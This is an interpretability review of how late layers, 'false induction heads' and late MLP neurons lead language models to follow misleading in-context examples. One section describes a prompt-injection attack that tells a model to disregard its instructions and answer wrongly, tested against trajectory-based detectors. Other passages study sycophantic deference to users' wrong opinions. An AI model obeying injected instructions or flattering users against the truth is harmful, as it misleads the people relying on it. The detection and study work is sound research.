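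The tuned lens and the logit lens find the same rise and fall in accuracy, though in different models, so overthinking is less likely to be an artefact of the logit lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it might output "positive" for a favourable review only because later layers normally reach that answer, even if the layer it decodes hasn't. The logit lens has no trained part and can't make this mistake. Because the two lenses have different weaknesses, the pattern they share probably comes from the models themselves.

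### Detecting injected instructions

Belrose and colleagues then asked whether prediction trajectories could also reveal prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling the model to disregard its instructions and give a particular wrong answer. The attack worked well on most tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 67% to zero.

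For each prompt, Belrose and colleagues recorded the log probability that the tuned lens gave to each answer option at every layer, and joined these numbers into one vector. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on the vectors from normal prompts only, so the detectors could not learn to recognise the particular injection attack used in the test. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

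On five of the nine tasks, including BoolQ and SST-2, the better of the two detectors scored 1.00. On the other four, its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. The same detectors usually did worse with trajectories from the logit lens, scoring at most 0.78 on SST-2.

However, a simpler method that measures how far the hidden state at a single middle layer lies from those of normal prompts did just as well. This baseline also scored 1.00 on the five easy tasks, and it scored 1.00 on MC-TACO, a set of questions about time, where the tuned lens scored 0.74. The tuned lens was clearly better only on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions (0.81 against 0.57). So the trajectories contain a signal of the attack, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer them to an ordinary hidden state. The test also compared normal prompts with only one fixed form of attack, so a detector that flags anything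 unusual would do well on it but might raise false alarms over harmless text.

Halawi and colleagues ran their own small experiment with injected prompts. On eight tasks, GPT-NeoX was more accurate when they stopped it at layer 20 than when they ran it to the end. This is closer to their main finding because it shows accuracy falling in the late layers, not just an unusual trajectory.

### Do newer models do the same?

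The two papers' experiments on wrong examples use models from 2019 to 2023, the largest of which has 20 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a repeat of the layer-by-layer experiment with permuted labels on a model from 2025 or 2026.

Wrong examples still mislead current models. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a false scientific rule, several worked examples that followed it, and a question that called for the true answer. The prompts included hints that the rule had no authority, such as presenting it as someone's personal theory. Among responses that matched either the true or the false answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one 55% of the time. Five other models from 2026 ranged from 14% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 45% (Kimi K3). In the smaller Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of true answers by an average of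 30 percentage points, while removing the written rule raised it by 7.5. Li and colleagues did not measure accuracy at each layer.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to a repetition. Liu gave models eight examples that all carried the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, got none of these right. But the logit lens showed that layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, and by layer 14 this had fallen to zero. This looks like a much sharper version of overthinking, but two details weaken the evidence. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell from almost 100% to 49%, so about half of the drop occurs without misleading examples. And Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also have scored 100%. Calibration would have ruled this out. The newer models Liu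 tested, from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, failed in the same way, but Liu did not apply the lens to them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for a late reversal when a user states a wrong opinion. They asked Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The logit lens readings diverged at around layers 16 to 19, much as they do after Halawi's critical layers. But when the user was wrong, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer at any layer, so a model can have a critical layer without overthinking, that is, without later layers undoing an early correct answer.

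Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared prompts on which a model gave in to a wrong opinion with prompts on which it resisted. Pandey used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, how far apart the two groups were in the model's preference for the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then fell by more than half. Mistral 7B showed a similar fall in its last few layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the separation was greatest at the final layer. Pandey concludes that a distinct late override is replaced by a more distributed process in large models. That is possible, but the three models come from different companies, so size isn't the only difference between them. Also, because the measure compares two groups of prompts, a peak doesn't show that the middle layers had the right answer on the prompts where the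 model gave in.

The logit lens may also work less well on newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) studied stopping at an earlier layer to save computation. In Llama 2 7B, intermediate layers came to resemble the final one early and gradually. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models they tested, the resemblance stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply near the end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception, with intermediate outputs close to its final ones throughout. If the logit lens showed no overthinking in a recent model, the cause could be that the lens can't decode its middle layers. Repeating the experiment on such a model would also require a tuned lens, or some check that the middle layers are readable.

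## Which parts of the model copy the wrong answers?

Only attention heads can carry a wrong label from the demonstrations to the position where the model answers, because MLPs process each token separately. Late heads are therefore the obvious place to look for the cause of overthinking, although an MLP could strengthen a wrong label after a head has moved it there.

### Removing late heads and late MLPs separately

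Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of either the heads or the MLPs to zero in the late layers and left the other component in place. They counted as late the same layers that they had removed when stopping these models early. The table gives the average accuracies over the fourteen datasets, in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted: no late heads | Permuted: no late MLPs | Correct labels: full model | Correct: no late heads | Correct: no late MLPs |
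|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads raises accuracy under permuted labels by ten points, while removing the late MLPs makes no measurable difference. GPT-2 XL shows the same pattern more weakly. In GPT-NeoX, neither removal helps, and removing the late MLPs lowers accuracy by about five points when the labels are correct. The evidence that late heads copy the wrong answers therefore comes mainly from GPT-J, where stopping at an earlier layer also helps most.

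Halawi and colleagues suggest why the heads that copy wrong answers might be in late layers. A head reads the earlier tokens' hidden states at its own layer. If those states encode whether an example's label is correct only from the middle layers onwards, heads in earlier layers can't respond to that information.

### From induction heads to false induction heads

The proposed mechanism is a variant of the induction head, which researchers already knew about. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. The head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head favours "sat".

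The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the hidden state of the next token. The hidden state for "sat" then includes the fact that "cat" came just before it. When "cat" appears again, the induction head finds "sat" by matching on that fact.

Olsson and colleagues also propose that large models contain a looser version of induction heads, which matches tokens that are similar rather than identical. They have causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small models without MLPs, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

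A false induction head would be this looser version at work on a misleading prompt. Suppose the prompt labels onions as "sport" and then asks about beet. The head matches beet to onions, attends to the label that followed onions, and raises the score of "sport". Halawi and colleagues require three properties of such a head:

- It concentrates its attention on the labels in the demonstrations.
- It favours labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input.
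- It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

A prefix-matching score combines the first two. Write Att(x, yᵢ) for the share of its attention that head h gives to the i-th label when the model processes the new input x, and let c be the number of possible labels. The score is

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class as } x} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{c-1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other classes}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

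With three classes, a head might give 0.6 of its attention to the labels after other vegetables, 0.2 in total to the labels after sports and animals, and the remaining 0.2 to the rest of the prompt. Its score is then 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. In a balanced prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels might give 0.3 to each class, for a score of 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. Dividing by c − 1 compensates for the other classes having more labels in total than the right one.

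This formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are true. The same head would presumably promote correct labels if the examples were correct, so "false" describes the prompt more than the head.

Halawi and colleagues calculated the scores on the toy Unnatural dataset, using prompts with wrong labels. The scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layers. But they also rise in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late heads doesn't improve accuracy. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a head lowers accuracy, and removing heads provides stronger evidence.

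### Removing five heads

Halawi and colleagues took the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. This cut the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with incorrect labels by an average of 38.9% over the fourteen datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only about 1.3 points, so the gap shrank mainly because the model did better on prompts with incorrect labels. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it.

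"Overthinking the Truth" chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the result doesn't depend on picking the heads that worked best on the test data. The gains from stopping early may depend on that kind of selection. The result also means that heads which match vegetables with vegetables do something similar for film reviews and news topics. However, the comparison with removing random heads doesn't show that matching by class is what matters, because random heads mostly have nothing to do with the labels. A stricter control would have removed late heads that attend to labels regardless of class.

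The same five heads matter less when the examples are less consistently wrong. Removing them cut the gap by 31% with random labels and by 15% with half-correct labels. The results varied widely between datasets. With half-correct labels, the gap shrank by 66% on a dataset of sentiment in poems but grew by 20% on SICK. With random labels, it grew by 29% on one dataset and shrank by 116% on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, where removing random heads also shrank it by 47%.

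These percentages are unstable because some of the original gaps are small. On one dataset with half-correct labels, removing random heads more than tripled the gap, and this result accounts for nearly all of the random heads' poor average of −16.5%. The figure for permuted labels is more reliable because the average gap there is 28 points.

To test the third property, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. They measured how much more each head raised the permuted label's score than the correct label's. The five heads averaged 6.5, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five, whose standard deviation was 0.41. The heads clearly push towards the wrong label, at least on the toy dataset. But the lens normalises each head's output before decoding it, which can enlarge a small contribution, so the 6.5 doesn't measure how far the heads move the final answer.

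Most of the gap remains after the removal. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that setting a head to zero, rather than to its average output, may itself disturb the model.

The accuracies for GPT-J suggest a simpler reason, which is that much of the gap forms before the late layers. If the model stops at layer 16, the gap is already 16 points, compared with 28 at the end. Removing every late head leaves a gap of about 17 points, a reduction of 40%, which is hardly more than the five heads achieve alone. The five heads may therefore account for most of what late heads contribute, while the rest of the gap has an earlier source. (On the toy dataset, removing up to 75 of the highest-scoring heads did bring further gains.)

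### Which heads carry learning from examples?

Other heads could carry information from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled labels and replaced one head's output with that head's average output over prompts with correct examples. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

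They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten correct examples each. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and using zeros instead gave similar results. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models.

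Some heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. When they removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply, by about as much as it did without sparing any.

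This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, but they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also find that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. For learning a task from a few examples, their evidence suggests that function-vector heads matter more. Many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

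It isn't clear where false induction heads belong in this scheme, because Yin and Steinhardt identify induction heads by exact repetition of random tokens, whereas Halawi's score is based on matches by class. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy meanings. When they disabled the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Disabling the meaning-copying heads instead made the model worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms.

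A false induction head appears to need some of both, since it matches beet to onions by meaning and then promotes the exact label. Some of Halawi's five heads may also be function-vector heads. If function-vector heads encode whatever task a prompt demonstrates, they could also encode a wrong one, and they might account for some of the gap that forms before layer 16. This is a guess, because Yin and Steinhardt measured the effect of removing heads only on prompts with correct examples.

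### Learning a strange rule

Copying also can't explain everything that a model learns from examples. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a head that copies labels can't supply one that is missing from the prompt. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that follows the pattern answers 7. All six learned to do this to some extent, even when the required answer did not appear among the examples.

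In Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the behaviour to three groups of heads. They propose that it works as follows:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is 3. Heads that attend to the previous token register the mismatch there.
3. At the final equals sign, "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers and pass on the rule "add one".
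4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to settle the output.

The heads add one to the ordinary answer through their combined effect, and no single head implements the whole rule. One head raises the score of the number that is one more than the ordinary answer, another lowers the score of the ordinary answer, and a third raises the scores of all larger digits.

With sixteen examples, Gemma's answer fit the strange rule 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those heads' outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums. After that, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

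This is a far more complete reversal than zeroing Halawi's five heads produced, but the two interventions aren't equivalent. Zeroing a head only removes information. The replacement outputs come from a prompt that demonstrates ordinary addition, so they may also push the model towards the ordinary answer.

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues likewise describe the model as handling permuted labels in two steps, first classifying the text and then swapping the labels. If so, GPT-J's late layers carry out the task that the prompt demonstrates, but this can't explain the harm done by random labels.

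The appendix also warns against removing such heads to make models more truthful. The six heads in Gemma help with other tasks that need an unusual second step, such as shifting letters in a cipher or adding in base 8, where 13 + 35 makes 50. When Ye and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs on 300 base-8 problems, the model gave the ordinary base-10 sum every time. Halawi and colleagues report that removing the heads they identified reduced performance only slightly, but they measured this on ordinary classification with correct labels. That test can't show whether the model has lost the ability to follow unusual examples when the user wants it to.

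### Late MLP neurons in Qwen3

Newer evidence suggests that late MLPs also play a role. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B prompts that teach false scientific rules through worked examples, and compared each prompt with a version that kept the false rule and the question but left out the examples. Using 486 false rules, they searched the last 12 of the model's 36 layers for neurons (single numbers computed inside an MLP) that became more active when the examples were present and that directly favoured the misleading answer. The highest-ranked neurons were mostly in the last three layers.

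They then tested these neurons on 209 other rules by resetting each neuron to its value without the examples. Resetting the top 50 neurons raised the true answer's score relative to the misleading one's by 0.07, which improves the odds of the true answer by only about 7%. Resetting random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Smaller sets of the top neurons did less than the top 50. With the top 20, the increase was 0.047 with a standard error of 0.035, which could easily be chance. Deleting the examples has a far larger effect on the Qwen3 models, so these neurons can explain only a small part of how the examples mislead them.

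The result conflicts less with Halawi's emphasis on heads than it appears to. Li and colleagues did not search the heads, and an MLP at the answer position gets information about the examples only through heads. The tasks also differ. In one of Li's prompts, a false law of mechanics gives a force of 24 newtons instead of the correct 8. The number 24 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to calculate it, and MLPs may well contribute to that. In Halawi's tasks the wrong label is already in the prompt, so the model can just copy it, which could be why removing the late MLPs made no difference in GPT-J.

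Li and colleagues also report that larger Qwen3 models are easier to mislead, though the effect appears almost entirely in the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. Among responses that matched either the true or the misleading answer, the share of true ones was 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 27.7% at 4 billion, 27.5% at 8 billion and 24.1% at 14 billion. From 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on a general test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%.
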